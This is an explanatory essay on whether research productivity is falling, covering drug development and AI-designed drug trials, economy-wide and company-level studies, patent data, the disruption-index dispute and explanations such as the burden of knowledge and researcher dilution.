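Annual drug approvals rose from 22 in 2016 to 59 in 2018, so single years are a poor guide. Approvals averaged about 46 a year from 2016 to 2020 and 47 from 2021 to 2025. If they continue at the pace set so far in 2026, the year will end with about 60, slightly above the 2018 total.

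Approvals were nearly level over the decade to 2025, so any real growth in spending meant fewer drugs per dollar. Large companies' research spending rose again in 2024, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*. The institute, which belongs to a company that sells health data and runs clinical trials, reports in *Global R&D Trends 2026* that spending slowed in 2025 but stayed well above its pre-pandemic level. Trials also took longer in 2025, and the gaps between them grew by three months, so the previous two years' productivity gains didn't last.

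Scannell's verdict has become more cautious. His essay described a "distinct uptick" in some measures since 2010, but he told Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat". The second description seems to fit the longer record better. The average cost of developing a new drug has probably stopped rising, but it hasn't fallen much. Productivity remains close to its lowest point, and doubling it would undo only nine of the sixty years of decline.

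### Have AI-designed drugs done better?

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests whether it is safe, Phase II whether it seems to work, and Phase III whether it works in a large group of patients. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) looked at drugs from more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI, counting a drug if AI had helped to design it, choose its biological target or find a new use for it. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, in their study, 21 of the 24 drugs that had finished Phase I succeeded (about 87%), as did four of the ten that had finished Phase II.

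Historically, 40% to 65% of drugs have passed Phase I and about 40% have passed Phase II. The Phase I result is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since 21 successes out of 24 implies a true rate of at least about 69%. The Phase II result, four successes out of ten, is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 17% and 69%, so it is weak evidence either way.

Newer data follow the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed Phase I over the latest three years, a substantially higher share than for other drugs at similar companies. The AI-enabled drugs did about as well as the others in Phase II, and too few had completed Phase III for a comparison. Success rates across the industry were unchanged.

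A chemist can make a molecule safer without knowing whether its target matters to the disease, which would explain why the advantage appears only in Phase I. But AI companies may also have picked easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most of these drugs rely on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland lends this some support, since the largest group in the IQVIA sample used AI to design a molecule for a target that was usually already known. Comparing companies of the same size doesn't correct for differences in project difficulty.

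Some individual drugs have got further. AI helped to find the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites, in which patients tolerated the drug well and the benefit grew with the dose. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which some lists count as AI-designed, beat a rival from Bristol Myers Squibb in a direct comparison, as Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. The FDA expects to decide on it in March 2027. No AI-designed drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), although this depends on what counts as AI-designed, because the FDA doesn't record whether companies used AI.

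Even a much higher pass rate in Phase I would save less than it appears to. Suppose that 75% of AI-designed drugs pass Phase I instead of 50%, and that their chances afterwards are the same as for other drugs. The same number of initial candidates would then produce 50% more approved drugs. But 50% more candidates would also go through Phase II and Phase III, so the cost of those trials per approved drug would stay the same. Spending up to the end of Phase I would fall by a third per approved drug. If that spending is half of the total, the cost of a new drug would fall by a sixth, reversing a little over two years of Eroom's law. Faster or cheaper laboratory work would add to the saving.

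A higher success rate in Phase II would be worth far more. If it doubled, companies would need half as many candidates for each approved drug, and would spend half as much per approved drug up to the end of Phase II. Scannell thinks companies need better models of disease to achieve this. He says that training AI on data from poor disease models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more hopeful about companies that start with data from human patients and use AI to get more out of that data.

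## Is output per researcher falling across whole economies?

National totals include new fields of research as well as old ones, so they should show any gains that a study of one industry misses.

### The American economy since the 1930s

For the United States as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure output as the average growth of total factor productivity in each decade. They measure effort as national investment in "intellectual property products", divided by the average pay of male graduates. That investment is mostly research and development, but also includes software, books, music and films. Effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year. Productivity growth was somewhat lower at the end of the period than at the start, so research productivity fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year.

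Rising effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and the slowdown in growth adds a further factor of less than two.

If research productivity falls by 5% a year, it halves about every 13 years. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) put this as research effort having to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. It also wrongly reported that crop yields were declining by about 5% a year, when only the productivity of crop research was falling.

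With β above 3, r is a little under a third. Total factor productivity rose by roughly a quarter with each doubling of research effort, close to the result for corn and far below the one for chips.

The count of research effort leaves out work done abroad, although American companies use foreign discoveries. Research in China has grown very quickly, so including it would probably make the decline steeper. Total factor productivity reflects some changes that have little to do with research, such as workers moving from badly run companies to better ones. Bloom and colleagues accept both points but don't think reasonable corrections would change the basic result.

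### Companies in three countries

Company records offer a check on the national totals. Bloom and colleagues took American listed companies that had reported research spending since 1980, and divided each company's growth by its effective number of researchers. They measured growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker, averaging each over a decade. They compared each company only with itself, so a company had to appear in at least two successive decades. They also dropped decades in which a company shrank.

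With sales as the measure, 1,712 companies met these conditions in two decades. Their research effort doubled from one decade to the next, while their research productivity fell by a factor of 3.9. Among the 149 companies with records for all four decades, effort rose by a factor of 14 and research productivity fell by a factor of 40. Research productivity rose at fewer than a quarter of the companies in each group.

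Boeing and Hünermund repeated the exercise for Germany and China, and the OECD's *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* sets out their results. The German data come from an innovation survey of 64,902 companies between 1992 and 2017, many of them small and privately owned. The Chinese data cover the 3,947 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2001 and 2019. Only 1,121 German and 516 Chinese companies had records for two consecutive decades.

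| Sample | Years | Measure of growth | Rise in effort per year | Fall in research productivity per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | total factor productivity | 4.3% | 5.1% | 13 years |
| US listed companies, three decades | 1980–2015 | sales | 6.7% | 11.1% | 6 years |
| US listed companies, three decades | 1980–2015 | sales per worker | 2.4% | 4.5% | 15 years |
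| German companies | 1992–2017 | average of several | 3.3% | 5.2% | 13 years |
| Chinese listed companies | 2001–2019 | average of several | 21.9% | 23.8% | 3 years |

The Chinese figure is less alarming than it looks. Chinese companies did little research at the start of the period, and a company catching up with foreign technology can grow very fast with few researchers. When Boeing and Hünermund compared only 2010–14 with 2015–19, the decline was 7.3%, much closer to the American and German rates.

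Following the same companies for decades also exaggerates the decline, because companies tend to grow more slowly as they get older and larger, whatever happens to the supply of ideas. Among American companies with three decades of sales records, research productivity fell 11.1% a year while research effort grew 6.7% a year, so slower sales growth accounts for about two fifths of the fall. The national totals don't have this problem, since new companies replace old ones.

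Company growth is also an imperfect measure of new ideas. A company can grow by taking customers from a competitor, which may add little to the economy. It can also grow by using other companies' discoveries, so if it has fewer of those to use, its own researchers will seem less productive. The OECD essay mentions both problems, which matter a good deal for the evidence on the other side.

### Why did managers keep hiring?

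If research at a typical company had become 8% to 10% less productive every year, the people who manage research budgets should have noticed. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, point out that trade publications such as *R&D World* hardly discuss such a decline, although people in drug development do. They also argue that lower returns should have led companies to cut research, other things being equal, but companies have kept spending more on it.

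But managers may not have seen a decline, because they care about the money each researcher brings in, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and sales of $1 billion, growing 5% a year. That is $50 million of extra sales a year, or $500,000 per researcher. Later it has 1,000 researchers and sales of $10 billion, still growing 5%. By the percentage measure, its research productivity has fallen tenfold, but the extra sales per researcher are still $500,000, so the manager would be right to keep hiring.

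The statistical results in the same paper are harder to dismiss. Ando and colleagues use Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how much more a company produces, with the same labour, materials and machinery, when its accumulated research is 1% larger. This elasticity rose substantially, and the return on an extra dollar of accumulated research doubled.

A doubled return is odd, since companies should keep adding research until the last dollar spent only just covers its cost. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research both fell over the period, so Ando and colleagues infer that old research must be losing its commercial value faster, which raises the return companies need. For example, if a company pays 5% interest and its research loses 15% of its value each year, it needs a return of 20%. If interest falls to 3% but the return it needs doubles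 to 40%, the annual loss must be 37%.

They think competition explains the faster loss. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program introduced in 1979, soon faced more than 18 rivals and lost its lead after Lotus brought out a better design in 1983. If this has become more common, research can be very effective for the company that does it and still add little to the combined growth of all companies.

A rising elasticity is also compatible with falling research productivity, because a higher elasticity means only that returns diminish less steeply. The elasticity is a company-level measure similar to r. If it is 0.1, a company has to increase its accumulated research by 10% a year to raise its productivity by 1% a year, and if its accumulated research stops growing, so does its productivity.

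It isn't even clear that the elasticity has risen. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, estimate a similar relationship for American manufacturing and find the opposite. The elasticity is consistently higher for 1987–2006 than for 1987–2022 as a whole, both across industries and among listed companies. Ando and colleagues include many small unlisted companies, which might explain the difference. But they also cite a study by Lucking and colleagues that found a rising elasticity among listed companies, so coverage can't be the whole explanation.

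### From research to patents, and from patents to growth

All of the estimates so far infer the supply of ideas from growth, so they will show a fall in research productivity even if growth disappoints for some other reason, such as tighter regulation or weaker competition. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, try to avoid this problem by using patents as a direct measure of ideas. They ask first whether research still produces patents, and then whether patents are still associated with growth.

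To do this, they matched American patents to the Census Bureau's records of nearly all private employers from 1977 onwards. They counted patents by the year of application and stopped in 2016, because the patent office can take years to decide. To check quality, they also counted citations by other companies within five years, and "breakthrough" patents, which are the top 5% of all patents since 1836 by how much their text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

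Their simplest test divides patents by inflation-adjusted research spending. By the mid-2010s companies were getting about 1.5 times as many patents per dollar as in the late 1970s, and citations per dollar had also risen. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the personal computer and internet boom, then fell back, but ended above where they started. Adjusting for wages instead of prices would probably have made the increases larger, since researchers' pay has risen faster than prices.

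Economists in the 1980s and 1990s found that patents per research dollar were falling. Fort and colleagues also find a fall when they look only at listed companies, but those companies' share of American patents dropped from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers' share dropped from over 70% to 30%, as software, telecommunications and professional services companies took their place. A study of large listed manufacturers, the source of most of the older data, would miss much of this newer research.

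An average can rise just because the mix of companies has changed, so the next test follows each company over time. In the late 1970s, a company that raised its research spending by 10% later got about 2.5% more patents. By 2012–16, it got about 4.6% more. Other versions of the test used the payroll of research laboratories, of professional and management offices, or of the whole company as the measure of research input. In these versions, the percentage increase in patents from a given percentage increase in input was generally flat or rising over time.

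These estimates don't prove that the spending caused the patents. A company with a promising invention may increase its research budget and apply for patents at the same time. But this could explain the trend only if it had become steadily more important over four decades.

Fort and colleagues then test whether companies' patenting has declined for reasons unrelated to their own research input. They find a statistically significant decline in only two of 18 versions of the test, but one of these uses the most obvious comparison, ordinary patents against research spending. That result may be partly technical, because the model also allows the elasticity to rise over the same period, and a steeper line can start lower and still end up higher. The simple ratio of patents to spending avoids this problem, and it rose.

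The last part of the test concerns growth. When a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew about 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. So the link between a company's patents and its growth has, if anything, become stronger. But growth not explained by a company's patents, size or age in the model rose until the early 1990s, then declined steadily, ending near its 1977–82 level.

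### Do patents measure ideas?

Companies keep many inventions secret instead of patenting them, and some patents are worth far more than others. If companies have started to patent inventions that they would once have kept secret, patents per dollar can rise even if companies have no more ideas than before. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that ideas outside the patent system might be getting harder to find.

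Their quality measures help, though each has a problem. As the number of patents grows, there are more later patents to cite each one, so citations can rise even if quality doesn't. The breakthrough measure is probably better, but it surged and then fell, which looks more like the arrival of one new field than a steady supply of ideas. A different index, which measures how "disruptive" patents are, has declined.

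Fort and colleagues' best evidence that patents haven't become worthless is the link between a company's patents and its growth, which should have weakened if companies were filing more and more trivial patents. But a patent is also a right to exclude competitors. If patents have become more useful for this purpose, companies with patents will grow faster at the expense of others. The regression would then show a stronger link, along with lower growth for companies in general, which is the pattern that Fort and colleagues found. They raise a version of this possibility, noting that companies with more than 10,000 employees have regained about 70% of breakthrough patents. This explanation would also fit the fiercer rivalry that Ando and colleagues describe.

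Even if patents measure ideas perfectly, counting them measures progress in fixed steps, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure it in percentages. So if patents measure ideas, the rise in patents per dollar is evidence that β is below 1 (with λ at 1). For β to be zero, as in Romer's model, patents per dollar would have to rise as fast as the total stock of patents.

Suppose the stock tripled over the period. New patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold, so they fell by half as a percentage of the stock. That implies a β of about 0.6 and an r of about 1.6, meaning that 1% more research effort eventually produces 1.6% more patents.

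This can be consistent with the much lower r for the American economy, because productivity doesn't rise one for one with patents. If 1% more patents raise productivity by 0.2%, then 1% more research effort raises productivity by about 0.3%, which is roughly what Bloom and colleagues found. The 0.2% is within the range of 0.12% to 0.37% that Fort and colleagues estimate for individual companies. The tripling is only an assumption, so the close match means little, but both sets of results could be correct.

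### Could a growing number of products hide the progress?

National totals could still be misleading if the extra researchers are working on extra products. Ten researchers might improve one model of car by 5% a year, and a hundred might improve ten models by 5% each. Growth is 5% in both cases, so research productivity appears to have fallen tenfold, although it hasn't changed for any single model.

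Spreading research over more products can't explain the results for corn or chips, where the product stayed much the same. It could explain the national totals, but only if the number of products grew as fast as research effort. Bloom and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of products grows in line with the population. The American population grew about two and a half times between 1930 and 2010, so a 23-fold rise in research effort would leave about nine times as many researchers for each product.

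Growth could also come mainly from new products. Bloom and colleagues consider an extreme case in which nobody can improve an existing product, and all growth comes from inventing new ones, as when electric power followed steam. The national totals are a direct test of this case, because a valuable new product should raise total factor productivity. In those totals, research productivity fell 41-fold.

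### Do growth statistics miss improvements in quality?

That test works only if the statistics record what new products are worth. Statisticians adjust the price of computers for quality, but it is hard to do the same for a better medical treatment or a free online map. If they miss some improvements, true growth is higher than recorded growth.

However, mismeasurement can explain the apparent fall in research productivity only if the error has grown, because a constant error wouldn't produce a decline. Suppose that recorded growth has stayed at 2% a year since 1977 and that statisticians missed nothing at the start. Research effort has roughly tripled, so constant research productivity would require true growth of 6% a year. Statisticians would now be missing 4 percentage points of growth a year. Over a decade, true output would rise by 79% and officially measured output by 22%.

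An error that large is hard to believe, though a smaller one could explain part of the decline. Research productivity also fell for chips and corn, where output is measured in transistors and bushels, without a price index.

Another gap in the results for individual companies is that Fort and colleagues count only sales by establishments in the United States. American companies increasingly do their research and marketing at home and have their products made abroad, and some also shift profits abroad. The figures therefore miss part of the return on these companies' research, and probably a growing part.

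### What both sides agree on

Fort and colleagues find the same pattern as Bloom and colleagues. In Fort's data, growth in sales per worker has been fairly flat since 1977 while research spending has nearly tripled, so growth per research dollar has fallen by about two thirds. Both groups accept this fall but disagree about how much of it is due to ideas becoming harder to find.

The table shows how Fort and colleagues break down the sales growth of companies with patents. The figures are percentage points over each five-year period, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

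| Period | Total growth | From patents | From employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents contributed an average of 2 points per period in the first twenty years and nearly 3 in the next twenty. If research spending grew steadily, it was about 80% higher in the second half than in the first, and the growth patents contributed per research dollar fell by about a quarter. This estimate is very rough because the figures are rounded, but it suggests a much smaller decline than the one in total growth per research dollar.

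Employment and "everything else" account for most of the shortfall. Together they contributed 39 points in the first twenty years and 14 in the next twenty. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the Census Bureau's data on finance companies begin in 1992, which inflates growth in 1987–92.

But "everything else" also includes some of the effects of ideas. When one company's invention makes other companies more productive, the model counts the gain in this column, not under patents. If new inventions have become less useful to companies other than their owners, this column would shrink while the patent column still looked healthy. Fort and colleagues suspect that fewer ideas are spreading between companies, and they suggest that large companies may have become better at keeping rivals away from their ideas. But the figures would also fit if new ideas were simply useful to fewer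 companies. Their test can't tell these two explanations apart, so it doesn't rule out that widely useful ideas are getting harder to find.

### Have markets become worse at using ideas?

The 2025 Asterisk article *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* draws on an earlier draft of the Fort paper to argue that the problem is in markets. In its example, researchers develop a better seed but farmers never buy it, so yields stagnate and crop research looks unproductive.

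The article also cites Decker and colleagues, who found that the average company's productivity grew as fast as before, but that less productive companies gained market share from more productive ones. Akcigit and Ates attribute most of this kind of change to lagging companies no longer catching up with the leaders.

The 2026 paper only partly supports the claim that markets reward innovators less than they used to. Companies whose stocks of patents grow faster still see faster growth in sales per worker, and their advantage has widened. Asterisk relies instead on stock market evidence that an average new patent now adds less to its owner's value.

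Lashkari and Pearce tested the idea that leaders have pulled away while everyone else has stagnated. Productivity in American manufacturing grew quickly until 2007 and hardly at all between 2010 and 2022. When they defined leaders as the largest tenth of companies in each industry, they found that productivity growth slowed among both leaders and followers. When they defined leaders by productivity instead, the leaders' productivity kept growing. Most of those companies are too small to affect the total, as one would expect if productive companies have trouble gaining market share. But that doesn't explain why growth also slowed at the largest companies, which had no such trouble, while research spending rose.

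The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests other causes, including slower workforce growth, which reduces the number of start-ups, and the political influence of large companies. Goldschlag, a co-author of the Fort paper, found in separate work with Alex Tabarrok that federal regulation alone can't explain the loss of dynamism. The growth of research may also have drawn in people who would have been better at other work. Ekerdt and Wu argue that this lowers average research productivity only while the share of people in research is rising.

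Most of these explanations concern the past forty or fifty years, but the record for the American economy starts in the 1930s. If bad markets explained the entire 41-fold fall, fixing them would have to make growth more than twenty times as fast as it was in the 1930s. If they explained just the fall since 1977, fixing them would have to make growth about three times as fast as it is now. Markets could plausibly account for some of that gap, but are unlikely to account for all of it.

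How much extra researchers could achieve depends on why output per researcher is falling. The Economic Innovation Group argues that even millions of AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom if companies are slow to adopt new ideas. If ideas themselves are the bottleneck, more researchers would raise growth, but research effort would have to keep expanding to sustain the higher rate.

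## Is science producing less per scientist, and why might it?

A scientific discovery shows up in economic statistics only after somebody has turned it into a product, which can take decades. A more direct approach is to check which papers later scientists cite and which discoveries they consider important.

### How the disruption index works

The best-known measure is the disruption index, also called the CD index, for consolidation and disruption. Curry and Waltman (2026) explain the idea behind it in *Disruption eruption*. If later papers cite a paper but not its references, the paper has probably broken away from that earlier work. If they cite the paper together with some of its references, it has probably added to that work.

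Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, give the formula:

$$CD = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The counts usually stop five years after publication. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a more disruptive paper.

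Suppose a paper P has two references, X and Y, and ten papers in the next five years cite at least one of the three.

| Number of later papers | Cite P | Cite X or Y | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | no | N_F |
| 2 | yes | yes | N_B |
| 3 | no | yes | N_R |

P scores (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3, so it is mildly disruptive. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced earlier models, scores 0.62.

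In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported in *Nature* that the average score had fallen sharply. Between 1945 and 2010 it fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. The finding came up in congressional hearings and speeches by White House officials, according to *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, a 2026 news article.

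### Did missing references create the decline?

If a database loses P's reference list, the three papers that cite only X or Y drop out of the calculation, and the two that cite P as well as X or Y now seem to cite P alone. P's score becomes 7/7 = 1, the highest possible. Any paper without recorded references gets this score as soon as someone cites it. If old records lack references more often than new ones, the average score will fall as record-keeping improves, even if science hasn't changed.

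Holst and colleagues argue that this is what happened. They noticed that a bug in plotting software had omitted from a chart in the original study 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1, although the averages included them. These were about 4% of the papers, but the decline almost disappears without them. For patents, it shrinks substantially. In SciSciNet, a second database, 97% of the papers that scored 1 had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues opened 100 of these papers and found that 93 cited earlier work.

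*Nature* published their critique on 12 August 2026 with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics had softened their title to "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", as listed by their university, VUB (2026). In another announcement, VUB still says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction.

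Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) challenge the critics' data in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, an earlier version of the reply. SciSciNet contains about three times as many works without references as their own source, Web of Science. A fifth of the SciSciNet works they could check were not research. These included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and 24 picture books about Curious George. Such material shrank from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which could by itself create a false decline in measured disruptiveness. Of the 100 papers the critics opened, 48 are also in Web of Science, and 45 of those have their references recorded there.

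This answers the spot check well, but it doesn't explain why the decline also nearly disappears in Web of Science when papers with the top score of 1 are left out. However, leaving out all of those papers must also exclude some that are truly disruptive.

Park and colleagues still find a decline after correcting their analysis. When they exclude all papers without references from the SciSciNet dataset, average disruptiveness falls by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they apply their critics' statistical model to Web of Science data, the disruptiveness score falls by 0.082. They compare this drop to the 0.091 gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

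But the corrected fall for papers, 0.082, is only about a fifth of the fall first reported, which was 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. For patents, the corrected fall is 0.155, roughly half the original. The model also adjusts for other changes, such as longer reference lists, so missing references may not account for the whole difference. Most of the original fall for papers probably came from changes in records and citation habits, and a much smaller decline remains.

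Both sides also compared the real citations with shuffled ones, in which each paper keeps its number of references and citations but the links between papers are random. Holst and colleagues found that the index falls about as much in the shuffled data as in the real data. Park and colleagues reply that shuffling leaves N_R nearly unchanged, so the two trends were bound to look alike. When they drop N_R from the formula, the real scores fall and the shuffled ones stay flat. But this second comparison adds little, because hardly any paper cites both P and P's references after shuffling, so the modified score was almost guaranteed to stay close to 1 in every year.

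Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, raise a separate problem with the index, which falls simply because scientists publish more. If ten additional papers cite X or Y but not P in the example above, P's score drops from 0.3 to 0.15, even though scientists' opinion of P hasn't changed.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote, lists 105 studies, and the large majority report a decline. One exception, by Petersen and others, found that trends between 1995 and 2015 were "at the level of noise" after adjustments. Wu and colleagues object that the steepest fall came before 1995.

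The total of 105 is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the studies use the same few citation databases and would share their faults. Studies that don't use citations are more informative. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines among car models, mobile phones and recordings of Brazilian forró music. But the earliest items in such datasets have few predecessors to resemble, which may make them look more original than they were.

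The inventory also lists fields with the opposite trend, often young ones. AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, according to Tang and colleagues, but Cao and Cai found that AI patents in nearly every category became less disruptive over two decades.

### More papers, but not more breakthroughs

Even a perfect disruption index wouldn't measure output per scientist. If scientists kept making the same number of breakthroughs but published many more routine papers, the average score would fall even though no one had achieved less.

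For research productivity, the number of highly disruptive papers matters more than the average disruption score. Wu and colleagues include a study of 41 million papers in which the share with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Science therefore resembles the drug industry, where a growing research effort produced a roughly constant number of new drugs each year. If the index reliably identifies the most disruptive papers, output per scientist has fallen even when counted in fixed steps.

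Patents may be different. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology. This fits the rise in patents per research dollar that Fort and colleagues found.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, suggest that the number of papers is itself part of the reason more papers don't bring more breakthroughs. They found that in large fields, citations concentrate on papers that are already famous, and new papers have more trouble becoming widely cited. When thousands of papers appear each year, scientists can't read them all, and citing the ones everybody knows is the easiest way to be understood. A good new idea may therefore never get enough attention to compete.

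If Chu and Evans are right, adding scientists to a crowded field lowers output per scientist even when plenty of ideas remain. In the idea production function, this would appear as a low λ. But fields also grow as they age. A new field may try many directions, settle on a productive one and grow because of it. Age would then cause both the field's size and its concentrated citations. Chu and Evans acknowledge they can't rule this out.

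### Asking scientists to compare discoveries

Asking scientists directly also avoids the problems of citation data. In 2018 Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. In an example from Clancy's *Science is getting harder*, a physicist might choose between the Compton effect, which won in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often scientists picked a discovery from each decade over one from another decade.

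*Science is getting harder* reports that physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s highest, when quantum mechanics was new. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the 20th century were rated higher than those from the first half, but there was no clear trend after 1950.

The number of scientists grew enormously over the same period. If each scientist were as likely as before to make a great discovery, the best discovery of each year should have become more impressive, because it would be the best of many more discoveries. Flat ratings in chemistry and medicine are therefore still some evidence of falling output per scientist.

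The comparison may favour older discoveries, because scientists learn their field from textbooks organised around them and recent discoveries have had less time to prove useful. The prizes also can't show whether the number of great discoveries has increased, since there is only one physics prize a year, however many discoveries deserve it.

This makes another of Collison and Nielsen's observations hard to interpret. Their graph stops at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won by 2018, a shortage they call "itself suggestive" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck*, 2018). Clancy adds that before the 1970s about 90% of prizes went to work published in the previous twenty years, compared with about half by 2015. The wait for a prize may have grown because the committees are finding fewer recent discoveries worth one,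 but it would also grow if great discoveries had become more common and had to queue.

### Have scientists used up the easy finds?

The simplest explanation for falling output per scientist is that earlier scientists already made the easiest discoveries. If so, researchers of equal ability and training would achieve less in an old field than in a new one, and output per scientist would keep falling even if the number of researchers stopped growing.

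The physics ratings fit this account well, since quantum mechanics opened up a set of basic problems that physicists could solve only once. The young fields in which disruptiveness rose also fit it well. In their 2023 study, Park, Leahey and Funk argued against this account because disruptiveness fell in all major fields at once, whereas fields should run out of easy finds at different times. That argument is now somewhat weaker, since missing references and longer reference lists would also produce a similar fall in every field.

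### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones, who is not the Charles Jones of the growth model, proposed a different explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008). He argued that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Scientists can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by specialising more narrowly, which means they need larger teams to cover what they don't know.

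If this is right, scientists should start making discoveries later, know less outside their specialty and work in larger groups. Jones found all three trends among inventors. In *Age and Great Invention* (2005), he found that Nobel laureates and famous inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its start, and didn't make up for the delay with more output in later life. Park and colleagues found that team size rose by 28 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, the largest of the changes in science that they compared.

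Larger teams have other possible causes, including expensive equipment and easier long-distance communication. A later start could partly reflect competition for jobs, if young scientists need more qualifications to get their own laboratory. The later start is better evidence than the larger teams, because it appears even among people who went on to win the highest prizes.

The delay in starting research careers is too small to explain much of the fall in research productivity on its own. If a career once had 40 productive years and now has 32, lifetime output falls by a fifth. Specialisation could reduce output much more. If a discovery that once took two people now takes four, output per person halves, unless the larger team makes a better discovery.

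### Weaker recruits

A growing workforce may also draw in people less suited to research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of workers employed in research tripled.

Ekerdt and Wu infer research ability from earnings because nobody measures it directly. In a survey that followed graduates over time, people who left research had earned less than those who stayed. Ekerdt and Wu assume that the people who leave are close to the borderline between research and other work, which would mean that borderline researchers are weaker than average. They combine this with the widening spread of earnings since 1960 in a model of how people choose their education and career. They also cite a study from Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral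 students dropped substantially after the government expanded doctoral programmes in 2002.

Most of the estimated decline comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who became researchers fell, which slightly raised the average ability of researchers. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the additional graduates were less able than earlier ones. Some may have been talented people who couldn't have afforded college in 1960, though in the model, the spread of earnings counts as evidence against this. Leavers may also have earned less for reasons unrelated to ability, such as being younger.

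Unlike the other explanations, dilution should stop lowering average ability once the share of people in research stops rising. It should also leave the best researchers as productive as ever, since it lowers only the average. But Park, Leahey and Funk found that disruptiveness fell even among Nobel-winning papers and papers in leading journals. This suggests that dilution isn't the only cause, although the finding is subject to the index's problems.

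Ekerdt and Wu calculate that correcting for dilution makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, because less of the past decline is permanent. The correction is smaller when applied to Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort. At 4.3% a year, that measure would have grown nearly 12-fold between 1960 and 2017. If the average researcher became half as able over that period, effort adjusted for ability rose about sixfold, or 3.1% a year. That would raise r for the American economy from just under a third to a little under a half. The increase would be smaller if dividing by wages has already captured some of the change in ability.

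The three explanations can all be true at once, and their effects multiply. If researchers were half as able and their working lives a fifth shorter, output per researcher would fall 2.5-fold. Research effort has risen nearly 12-fold without faster growth, so a fall of almost fivefold would remain unexplained. Specialisation and crowded fields could account for some of that, but much of it could be because ideas have become harder to find.

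### What AI has changed for scientists so far

In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. If a scientist who works 45 hours a week can now do the same work in 38, reinvesting the saved time could raise output by up to 18%. That equals about four years of growth in American research effort at its historical rate.

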